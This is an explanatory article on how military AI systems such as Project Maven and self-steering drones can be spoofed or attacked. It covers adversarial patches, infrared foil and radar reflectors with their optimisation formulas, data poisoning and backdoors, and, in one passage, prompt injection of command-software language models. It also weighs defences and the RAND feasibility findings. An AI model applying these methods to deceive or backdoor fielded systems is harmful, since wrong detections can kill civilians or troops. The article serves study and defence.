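# Spoofing and hacking of military AI systems, and the risk of fielding them before adequate testing

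## What is a military AI system, and where can an enemy interfere with it?

A military AI system is a weapon, sensor or command system that uses a trained model for part of its work. Engineers train the model on examples, such as thousands of aerial photographs with the trucks marked, instead of writing rules for its behaviour. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the marks. Armed forces use trained models to search drone video for vehicles, steer munitions over the last stretch of a flight and sort intelligence for commanders.

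An enemy can break into the computers that run a model, as with any other software. It can also tamper with the examples the model learns from, or with the images and text it receives in use, and defences against this tampering are less certain. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that widely used learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. Confidence in a military system therefore has to come largely from testing, and that testing comes late if troops already depend on the system.

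### Three systems

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began with a model that finds objects in sensor data. In a Department of Defense memorandum of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, Deputy Secretary Robert Work ordered a new team to apply computer vision to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The software had to detect objects, by locating them in the frame, and classify them, by assigning each to one of a fixed list of classes. The first list had 38 classes, according to a Department of Defense news story from that summer, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The team fielded its first models in Somalia within months. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts that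 special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. More than half of the early detections were wrong, although during one live raid an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

A self-steering drone carries a model of this sort on board. Pilots fly many Ukrainian attack drones by watching the picture from the drone's camera, which is called first-person view. They often lose that picture just before impact because of Russian jamming, which drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it, a Ukrainian drone analyst explains in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The Kolibri drone addresses this problem with a guidance module from the company The Fourth Law. The operator marks a target from up to 1,000 metres away, and the drone then locks on and completes the strike by itself,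 even against a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, DroneXL (2026) reports. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the computer in such a system compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly towards the match. A person still finds the target and decides to strike, which is typical of Ukrainian systems, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

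Command software is further from the weapon. The Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir built out of Project Maven, combines many data feeds on a single map. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each. When the user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or other strike assets, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Language models in the system also draft summaries and possible courses of action.

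The US began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. In written testimony to a House subcommittee that May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, claimed that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks, and put the number of users at over 50,000 (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The White House gave the same figure for all the targets US forces struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, so Stanley was crediting the software with a part in the whole campaign. His figure doesn't separate targets that a model found first from those already on a list, and it doesn't count the detections that analysts threw out. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples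 for Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026), and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir commented on Maven's performance to Al-Monitor (2026).

Maven's spread is easier to establish. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a second Pentagon official, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps has since opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

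### From sensor to weapon

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher parked under trees at the edge of a village. The picture passes through several people and machines before anyone fires at the launcher, and an enemy can interfere at nearly every step. Shaza Arif, in the Australian defence publication The Forge, lists sensors, communication links and the places where forces store and label data as possible targets.

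**The scene.** The enemy can interfere here without access to any computer. It can hide the launcher under a net or park a wooden copy beside it, as armies did long before AI. It can also attempt an evasion attack, which alters a trained model's input to cause a wrong answer, without changing the model itself. In the usual laboratory form, the altered image closely resembles the original. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that an attacker computes for the same purpose. A person may see the patch clearly without finding it suspicious.

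The drone depends on signals from its camera, its radio link and usually satellite navigation. Jamming can cut the radio link or block the navigation signal. Spoofing feeds a system false signals or appearances that it treats as real. If the drone accepts a false position, the system may attach the wrong coordinates to the launcher even when the model identifies it correctly.

**The training data.** The model's answer depends on examples that people collected and labelled months or years earlier. For Maven in 2017, government analysts and engineers cleaned the data and an outside company supplied labelling services, on classified networks as well as the unclassified one. Anyone with access to that work could attempt data poisoning, which means planting false or crafted examples in the training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a chosen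 trigger is present. The attacker usually plants the trigger in the training examples and later displays it in the scene, for example as a mark on the launcher's roof.

**The model file.** After training, the model is a file of parameters together with the code that runs it. An attacker who can change either doesn't need to poison any data. NIST classes altering the parameters as model poisoning, a category that also includes suppliers adding malicious code. Model files can also pass from one company to another. Kraus writes that when Google's Maven contract ended in 2019, another company took over maintaining Google's algorithms, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Nobody has alleged tampering in this case, but each handover gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the model.

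**The network.** The detection then appears on the map with everything else. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book. An intruder on the network can use ordinary hacking to steal, delete or alter records, without any knowledge of machine learning. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes blue outlines that mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Someone able to edit that layer could endanger a hospital without deceiving any model. An enemy can also physically attack the computers. Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, according to Stanley, though he did not say whether any military software ran there.

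**The operator.** A person looks at the yellow box and accepts or rejects it. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). How much the human check catches depends on the time available. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The head of the Pentagon's mapping agency has said Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. In exercises, an Army corps ran its targeting cell with about 20 people, while a comparable cell in the 2003 Iraq war used more than 2,000. The hourly rate and the staffing of 20 come from different settings, but if 20 people handled 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation and no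 time for anything else.

A language model may summarise reports on a village before a commander decides what to do there. In an attack called prompt injection, an enemy hides instructions in text or images that the model reads, to make the model follow them. The instructions could be in a captured document or an intercepted message, because intelligence services collect what the enemy writes.

**The weapon.** Once the commander approves, a missile or drone sets off. It again depends on satellite navigation and the radio link, and the enemy can jam or spoof both. If the weapon steers by its own camera, as the Kolibri does, it also depends on what the camera sees, so the enemy can try another evasion attack after the last human check.

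### Misses and false alarms

All this interference either stops the system from working, exposes its secrets, or makes it give a wrong answer. For a detector, a wrong answer is either a false negative, when it misses an object that is there, or a false positive, when it reports one that is not. For example, labeling a bus as a launcher is a false positive for launchers.

When a target is rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections even if the detector makes few mistakes. Suppose drones photograph 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and a detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. It reports 90 real launchers and 99 false ones, so more than half its alarms are wrong, although it misjudged only about 1 vehicle in 100. This may partly explain Maven's poor early record.

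A detector usually attaches a score to each object, and engineers choose the score above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. If the score is a reliable probability *p* that the object is a launcher, an alarm is worth raising when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. In war, however, how bad each error is changes along the path from sensor to weapon. A low threshold makes sense for an analyst's screen, because a false alarm there wastes a few seconds, while a missed launcher may fire on friendly troops. But once a weapon acts on the same alarm, a false alarm may kill civilians or the force's own soldiers. The analyst's threshold is then far too low, unless people between the sensor and the weapon remove the false alarms.

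The worst known case of a wrong target in the Iran campaign was a strike on 28 February that destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them pupils. US investigators have reportedly determined that the United States was responsible. Breaking Defense attributes the error to out-of-date intelligence about a site next to a Revolutionary Guard base. The case shows that an old record can do as much harm as a false one, but it is not evidence that anyone deceived Maven or that a model made a false detection.

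### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data and design. According to NIST, researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

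A foreign army cannot normally send test images to the Maven Smart System and read the replies, so it may have to attack command software with little knowledge of how the software will respond. Drones are more exposed because they carry their models over enemy territory, and some will come down intact. Unless the maker has protected the model file, a captured drone could give the enemy white-box rather than black-box access, and the enemy could then test attacks on the model for as long as it liked.

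### Attack, error and distribution shift

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. A plain error is a mistake on the kind of data the model was built for, and a good test on similar data gives a fair estimate of how often it will occur. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, and it makes that estimate unreliable. To address this, Stanley wants regional computing centres that can adjust models to the equipment found in the Indo-Pacific or to dialects in intercepted Middle Eastern speech. An attack differs from both because an opponent searches for an input that makes the model fail. A model that is right 99 times in 100 on ordinary pictures may be wrong every time on the picture an enemy chooses.

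These categories can overlap in the field. An army that repaints its vehicles or covers them with new netting causes a distribution shift, whether or not it intended to fool a model. Different causes can also look the same from outside. Combat footage from January 2024, described by the Institute for the Study of War, shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then veer away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russian Lancets reportedly had glitches in their lock-on mode at the time, so a plain error is the most likely explanation, but the video alone cannot confirm it. An investigator would want the drone's logs and the images its model received, but little can usually be recovered after the drone explodes.

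## How can an image or radar classifier be made to misidentify a target?

An attacker can make a trained model misidentify a target by calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then changing many pixels slightly to increase that error. The attacker leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Training uses almost the same calculation to adjust those parameters and reduce the error.

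### Why small changes add up

Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f* the model. The loss *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that solves this problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

The limit *ε* keeps the change too small for a person to notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "tank" for a bus, instead minimises the loss for that label.

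Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy set out a one-step solution in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a paper that Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, credit with one of the field's founding formulations:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*).

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the full allowance *ε*, whichever raises the loss.

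A linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the weights have an average absolute size of 0.02, and the image scores 1.5, which means 82 per cent "vehicle". The attacker shifts each pixel by 0.01, darker where the weight is positive and lighter where it is negative. One such shift lowers the score by about 0.0002, but there are 10,000 of them:

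10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.

The score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38 per cent, so the model no longer reports a vehicle.

Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, random shifts of 0.01 typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore pass a test on noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

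A deep network's response to a very small change in its input is usually close to linear, even though the network as a whole is not, so the gradient still points in a direction that increases the classifier's error. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### From pixels to paint

An army has to put its pattern into the physical scene because it can't edit the images inside an enemy drone. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that such an attack must survive sensor noise, motion, background clutter, and changes in viewpoint and lighting. Printing alone would erase a 1% change in brightness. Physical attackers therefore limit the area they alter instead of how much each pixel changes, so a patch can look quite different from the surface under it.

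To make the patch robust, the attacker optimises it over many simulated views at once. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, did this for cars seen from above. Their method amounts to choosing the patch *P* that minimises

average over simulated views of *S*(*P*) + *a* · *N*(*P*) + *b* · *V*(*P*).

*S* is the detector's highest confidence that the picture contains an object, *N* penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, *V* penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and *a* and *b* weight the two penalties. The program randomly changed the patch's size, brightness and contrast, added noise and rotated it by up to 20 degrees before pasting it onto each training photograph.

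Training a pattern on varied simulated conditions can make it much better at fooling a detector, but more variety isn't always better. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing patterns to hide people from drone cameras. In digital tests, the patterns hid the wearer from the detector 93 per cent of the time if training had covered several apparent sizes, and 59 per cent of the time if it had not. When Du and colleagues added simulated snow, rain and fog to the training, their roof patches for a street scene cut the detector's confidence by 60 per cent instead of 71.

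All these calculations need the model's gradient, and so white-box access. Without it, an attacker can optimise against a substitute model and hope that the result transfers to the target. It often does, probably because models trained on similar pictures come to rely on similar cues, but how well it transfers varies a great deal. Yan and colleagues optimised a pattern against Faster R-CNN, a widely used published detector. The pattern hid its wearer from Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector, 96 per cent of the time, but from YOLOv3, which has a different design, 40 per cent of the time. A pattern optimised against YOLOv8 worked against its successor, YOLOv9, 14 per cent of the time. An attacker with no access to the enemy's model cannot find out in advance how well an attack will transfer.

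### Aerial photographs

The strongest recent results on aerial pictures come from Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory. They trained an image generator to repaint cars in aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, in ways that lowered a detector's confidence. Each car was made to resemble either its surroundings or something common in that type of scene, such as trees. The attack was white-box and digital. When the cars matched their surroundings, Faster R-CNN's average precision, which combines misses and false alarms into one figure and is 100 for a perfect detector, fell from 98.3 to 18.3.

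Older attacks were much less effective in the same comparison. Two methods that add faint noise left average precision at 83.5 and 98.0, and two patch methods left it at 89.2 and 96.5. Detectors evidently resist tiny pixel changes better than the linear example suggests. The repainted cars also fooled detectors that had played no part in the optimisation, reducing their average precision from above 95 to between 11 and 39. Language models that accept images also became much worse at telling whether a vehicle was present, with accuracy dropping from 96 per cent to about 11 per cent.

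Fang and colleagues did not test the camouflage on a real vehicle, however. They projected it onto 3D-printed model cars and photographed them with a smartphone, and the detector's confidence clearly dropped. They acknowledge that the method edits single photographs and does not model the vehicle's shape or changes of viewpoint, so the paint scheme might fail when a drone sees the vehicle from the other side. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a defence-oriented study of patterns in a fixed set of colours, expressly makes no claim of physical stealth.

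Du and colleagues tested a white-box attack against the YOLOv3 detector on real cars filmed from above. They printed patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, fixed them to the roofs of three cars, and filmed from a tenth floor at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The patches lowered the detector's confidence by between 25 and 80 per cent, depending on the car and the light. A fall in confidence doesn't necessarily mean the detector misses the car. If a score of 0.9 falls by a quarter, to about 0.68, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still reports the car.

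Du and colleagues also tried strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips worked better than the roof patch in computer tests, but worse outdoors. For a white car parked in the sun, the strips cut confidence by 25 per cent and the roof patch by 72 per cent. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and gives the same figures, so both papers' outdoor results come from one trial.

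In Woo and Lee's digital tests, an optimised roof patch cut the detector's average precision from 56.2 to 6.0, while a random pattern of the same size, used as a control, cut it to 20.0. Covering the roof with a random pattern, which requires no knowledge of the model, was therefore enough to cause nearly three-quarters of the drop.

### Infrared

A thermal camera records emitted heat, so printed colours have little effect on it. Attackers instead use materials such as aluminium foil, which looks cold to the camera because it emits much less heat than a car's surface. The shape of the foil misleads the classifier, as the colours do in a printed patch.

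Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, built a 3D thermal model of a Mercedes and used white-box access to Faster R-CNN to optimise five foil shapes against it. They then put the stickers on two real cars and took 3,688 infrared images in car parks. The detector missed the cars 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent for foil cut at random and 0.7 per cent for bare cars. Unlike in Woo and Lee's test, the optimisation clearly caused most of the effect. In digital tests, the pattern also hid the car from six other detectors between 73 and 96 per cent of the time. However, the detector was one for driving, and the camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high, so its view was very different from a drone's.

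Zhu and colleagues had first tried the stickers on 1:24 scale models. Even without stickers, the detector missed 19 per cent of the models, compared with under 1 per cent of the real cars, so scale-model trials are a poor substitute for tests on real cars. Such trials are nevertheless common. The real-world tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, used printed patterns on 1:24 models of an Audi.

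A published success rate also depends on the detector's threshold. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a person walk towards a thermal camera, from 45 metres away to 15, carrying a foil shape. They had optimised the shape against YOLOv3 with white-box access. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the person.

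| Distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The foil lowered the detector's confidence, but at the threshold of 0.1 from the previous section's example, the detector still found this person about nine times in ten. Yong and colleagues found a worse form of the same weakness in earlier work. One published attack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and 10 per cent at 0.6.

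*AdvDyn* (2026) identifies blurred pattern edges and drifting temperatures as limits on existing infrared attacks, and proposes a surface whose heat emission an operator could adjust electrically.

### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud. People find the images hard to read, so a military is likely to rely on software to interpret them, and an attacker has less need to make a disguise look natural.

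Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack with corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that return a strong echo. They attacked AConvNet, a classifier that correctly identified 99.6 per cent of its test images. The images came from MSTAR, a public radar collection of military vehicles such as the T-62 tank. The simulated attacker knew the model but not the radar's viewing direction, and could place four reflectors with 30-centimetre sides on and around the vehicle. An optimiser chose their positions and angles over many simulated radar passes.

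With the reflectors in place, the classifier misidentified 69.1 per cent of the images it had previously classified correctly, which implies that its accuracy fell to roughly 31 per cent. Reflectors at random positions produced an error rate of only 7.4 per cent. The rate was 40.7 per cent with three optimised reflectors and 82.2 per cent with eight. Placements worked out on AConvNet transferred well to another network, AlexNet, where they caused a 76.9 per cent error rate, but those worked out on other networks transferred less well.

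These classifiers may be fooled partly because they learn to rely on the wrong part of the image. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) uses heat maps of which pixels matter to show that radar classifiers depend more on the background than on the vehicle. If so, a reflector in the grass beside a tank changes the part of the image that the classifier relies on most.

All of this has been done only in simulation. Lemeire and colleagues know of no attack of this kind validated in flight. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed a different pattern to suit electronic jamming, so the attacker would not have to place metal around each vehicle, but they too describe its physical use only as a possibility.

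### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. An attacker with a laser can add false points to the cloud or disrupt the real reflections so that an object disappears from it. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark built on recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, simulates both attacks, including one in which a roadside attacker creates a phantom parked vehicle.

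The available physical trials mostly concern a vehicle's estimate of its own position, so they give no detection rate for targets, but they do show that the sensor is open to attack. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of several metres on a ground vehicle, caused by a device that can follow and attack moving objects up to 50 metres away. Simulations had favoured adding points, but removing them worked better in the real trial, where the device could fill only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 scan lines. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) succeeded nearly every time against three positioning algorithms. A well-placed mirror can also create a phantom object, so an attacker may not need a laser.

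### What defences achieve and cost

**Adversarial training** adds attacked images to the training set. The developer looks for parameters *θ* that minimise the average, over the training images, of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimise over *θ* the average of max over *δ* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*).

In adversarial training, the program has to attack every image before learning from it. If each attack takes seven gradient steps, training takes about eight times as much computing. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), raised a network's accuracy under attack from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent on a standard set of small photographs, but its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The protection is also most reliable against the kind of change used in training, so training against faint noise does not prepare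 a model for a sheet of foil.

**Input filtering** cleans the picture before the model receives it, for example by compressing it, smoothing it or reducing the number of brightness levels. This takes little computing but removes fine detail, which matters when a distant truck covers only a few pixels. Zhu and colleagues tested four such filters, and adversarial training as a fifth defence, against their foil pattern. In digital tests, the attack succeeded 96.3 per cent of the time without a defence and between 88.8 and 94.8 per cent of the time with one. The filters' weak effect is unsurprising, since they remove fine noise and the foil shapes are large.

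Other filters try to find a patch and cut it out. In a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Woo and Lee, how accurately a filter located patches did not reliably predict whether the detector then detected the object.

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the whole system. If the system compresses each image, the attacker can include compression among the simulated views. Some defences seemed strong only because they contained a step through which an attacker could not compute a gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by replacing that step with a smooth approximation and averaging over any randomness. Seven of nine defences from a single conference depended on such obstacles, and the researchers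 defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

**Certified bounds** avoid this contest by proving that no change below a given size can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label gets at least a share *p* of the votes, the majority cannot change unless the attacker's change is longer than

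*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel shifts. With *σ* = 0.25 and 99 per cent of the votes, *R* is 0.58. The change in the linear example, 10,000 shifts of 0.01, has length 1 and so falls outside the guarantee. A patch that alters 1,000 pixels by 0.5 each has length 15.8, which is hopelessly outside it.

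Such guarantees also require a lot of computation. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter could guarantee a correct answer for 49 per cent of images in a large photograph collection against changes of length up to 0.5, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. That much computation would be hard to do on a small drone. Researchers have since developed certificates for patches, but these assume a maximum patch size, which a repainted vehicle would exceed.

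**Checking several sensors against each other** is a more practical defence, because paint that fools a colour camera may not fool a thermal one. The extra sensors add weight, use power and need careful alignment, and the designer must decide what happens when they disagree. If the system requires two sensors to report a target, an attacker can hide by defeating either one, but if one report is enough, the attacker can create a false target by deceiving either one.

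*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks on self-driving cars, reports that heat sources reduced the average precision of combined colour and thermal detection by about 45 per cent, only slightly less than the roughly 50 per cent for pedestrian detection. At night, a system may rely on the thermal camera because the colour image is dark, and a false heat pattern then determines the result. The survey argues for explicit checks on whether the sensors contradict each other.

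A narrower check can work well against a known trick. The lidar defence in *MirrorGuard* (2026) removed 96.3 per cent of the phantom points in nine real recordings of a mirror attack. In two ordinary drives with a vehicle ahead, it removed none of the 64,006 object-height points on the driven path. The second result matters at least as much as the first, because deleting a real obstacle would be the worst failure of such a filter. However, that result comes from only two drives.

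### DARPA's GARD programme

In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme on these attacks called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). The participants included IBM, MITRE, Two Six Technologies, the University of Chicago and Google Research. NDTV lists four public products. Armory is a platform for running repeatable tests of defences at scale. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for attacking and defending models. APRICOT is a dataset for measuring how well physical patches work against object detectors in real settings. Google's Self-Study repository contains "test dummies", simple versions of common defence ideas for researchers to practise on.

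GARD also passed some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley now heads. The field badly needed shared tests because defences kept failing when other people attacked them. Although the programme has "Guaranteeing" in its name, nobody can guarantee a defence against physical attacks of any size or shape. Zhu and colleagues published their results against five standard defences in 2024, five years after DARPA announced the programme.

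## Do these deceptions work on a battlefield?

Thousands of papers on fooling trained models appeared between 2013 and 2020, but attacks meant to hide objects from military AI pose less risk than this work implies, according to *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The researchers argue that most such attacks require too much knowledge of the model or an impractical means of delivery, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. The Pentagon, however, worries that its AI programs have serious vulnerabilities nobody has found yet, according to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*.

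Zhang and colleagues reproduced many published attacks but failed to reproduce others, and suspected that some papers reported only their best examples. They mainly doubted whether an enemy could put a computed pattern in front of the right sensor at a size the sensor could resolve.

### RAND's trials

The study's scenario is a search for one valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. A model processes each feed, another program combines the detections, and people review the results. The scenario limits the enemy to physically altering objects or signals, because an intruder who could edit data inside the network could also do more destructive things there. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work, so their conclusion applies only to hiding.

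In an outdoor trial, researchers fixed printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had white-box access to all three detectors, meaning they could inspect the models' internals. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. Outdoors, at about 100 feet, patches made two of the detectors report one Jeep as two objects, an error that did not hide the vehicle. Above roughly that height, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect vanished. A surveillance aircraft might watch from 250 kilometres away, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch for such distances would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for a truck to carry.

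Video makes hiding harder still. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle in 99 frames out of 100, and the detector's errors in different frames are independent. At 30 frames a second, the detector will still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which is often enough to track it. But consecutive frames show the same patch from almost the same angle, so the detector will probably fail on many of them together, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer at a time.

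In the radar test, the researchers simulated a corner reflector one foot wide in the centre of each vehicle. The detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32, but retraining on examples with the reflector restored it to 56. A reflector also makes a bright spot in the image, which could prompt the searching side to send a camera for a closer look. The retraining result offers limited reassurance, because the reflector was always in the same place. An attacker who varied the positions and angles, as in Lemeire and colleagues' simulations, would force the defender to train on far more varied examples.

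The speech test best supports the claim that simple methods can work better than computed ones. A program for identifying Mandarin speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings. A computed disturbance that listeners could barely hear lowered this to 70 per cent. Plain static lowered it to 56 per cent, and a reduced sampling rate lowered it to 32 per cent, although a listener would not notice a sampling rate cut by a tenth. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the computed attack's inventors designed it to corrupt transcripts. It could fool a transcription program every time, for example by turning "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward", if the attacker knew the model and fed the sound file in directly. When Zhang and colleagues played the sound into a microphone and sent it by radio, the attack failed.

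### How well the finding holds up

Zhang and colleagues attacked a small image classifier with the one-step gradient method and varied what the attacker knew. The claim that attackers need a lot of knowledge is the weakest part of the study, as its figures show.

| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither training data nor design | 18% |
| Training data only | 16% |
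| Design only | 15% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| The complete model | 8% |

The classifier chose among ten equally common classes, so guessing would have scored 10 per cent. An attacker who knew nothing about the model therefore did nearly as much damage as one who had a copy of it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the images, each only 32 pixels square, were very uniform, which may have made the attacker's substitute model unusually similar to the target. The attacker could also change every pixel, which an army using paint cannot do.

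The results of more recent tests on realistic pictures, such as Fang and colleagues' tests of repainted cars and Yan and colleagues' tests of clothing patterns, vary much more. An enemy without access to the model can still fool it, but cannot count on doing so.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, improve the enemy's chances. If a drone maker adapts a published detector to its own targets, the enemy can start from the same detector and build a closer substitute. The enemy may also get the model itself from a captured drone. The RAND study considers a remedy in which the defender splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part and switches to a spare after a theft. The spares were weaker. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10 to 12 per cent under black-box attack, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on everything. Zhang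 and colleagues would accept weaker models only if theft was likely, which may well be the case for a force that loses drones over enemy territory.

Their objection about size also matters less for attack drones than for surveillance aircraft, because a patch too small to resolve from far away grows in the picture as the drone flies towards it. Du and colleagues' roof patches still had an effect at 60 metres, about twice the height at which the Jeep's patches stopped working, and Zhu and colleagues' foil stickers worked on real cars at roadside height. Both teams had white-box access, however. RAND's conclusion is therefore still convincing for aircraft that watch from far away, but much less so for a cheap drone in the last seconds of its flight.

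### The Marines and the cardboard box

In the clearest known case of troops deceiving a trained model, the troops needed no computed pattern. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds an interview with him. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to warn a squad of approaching people. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. Business Insider reports that on the seventh day they placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected.

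All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, the DARPA official who described the trial to Scharre, recalled that the pair under the box giggled the whole way. The Marines evaded the model because it had learned to recognise people walking, and they moved in other ways.

Root's account is first-hand, so this counts as a confirmed deception of a trained model, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for a fielded system. The Marines faced a prototype and knew what was in its training data because they had supplied it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023.

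The trial nevertheless exposes a gap in the RAND argument. Zhang and colleagues treat cheap, ordinary tricks as a reason to worry less about attacks on AI. A cave hides a launcher from people and models alike, so using AI makes little difference there. But someone giggling inside a cardboard box would probably not get past a sentry. An army that replaces the sentry with a detector acquires a new weakness, which an enemy can exploit without computing an adversarial patch.

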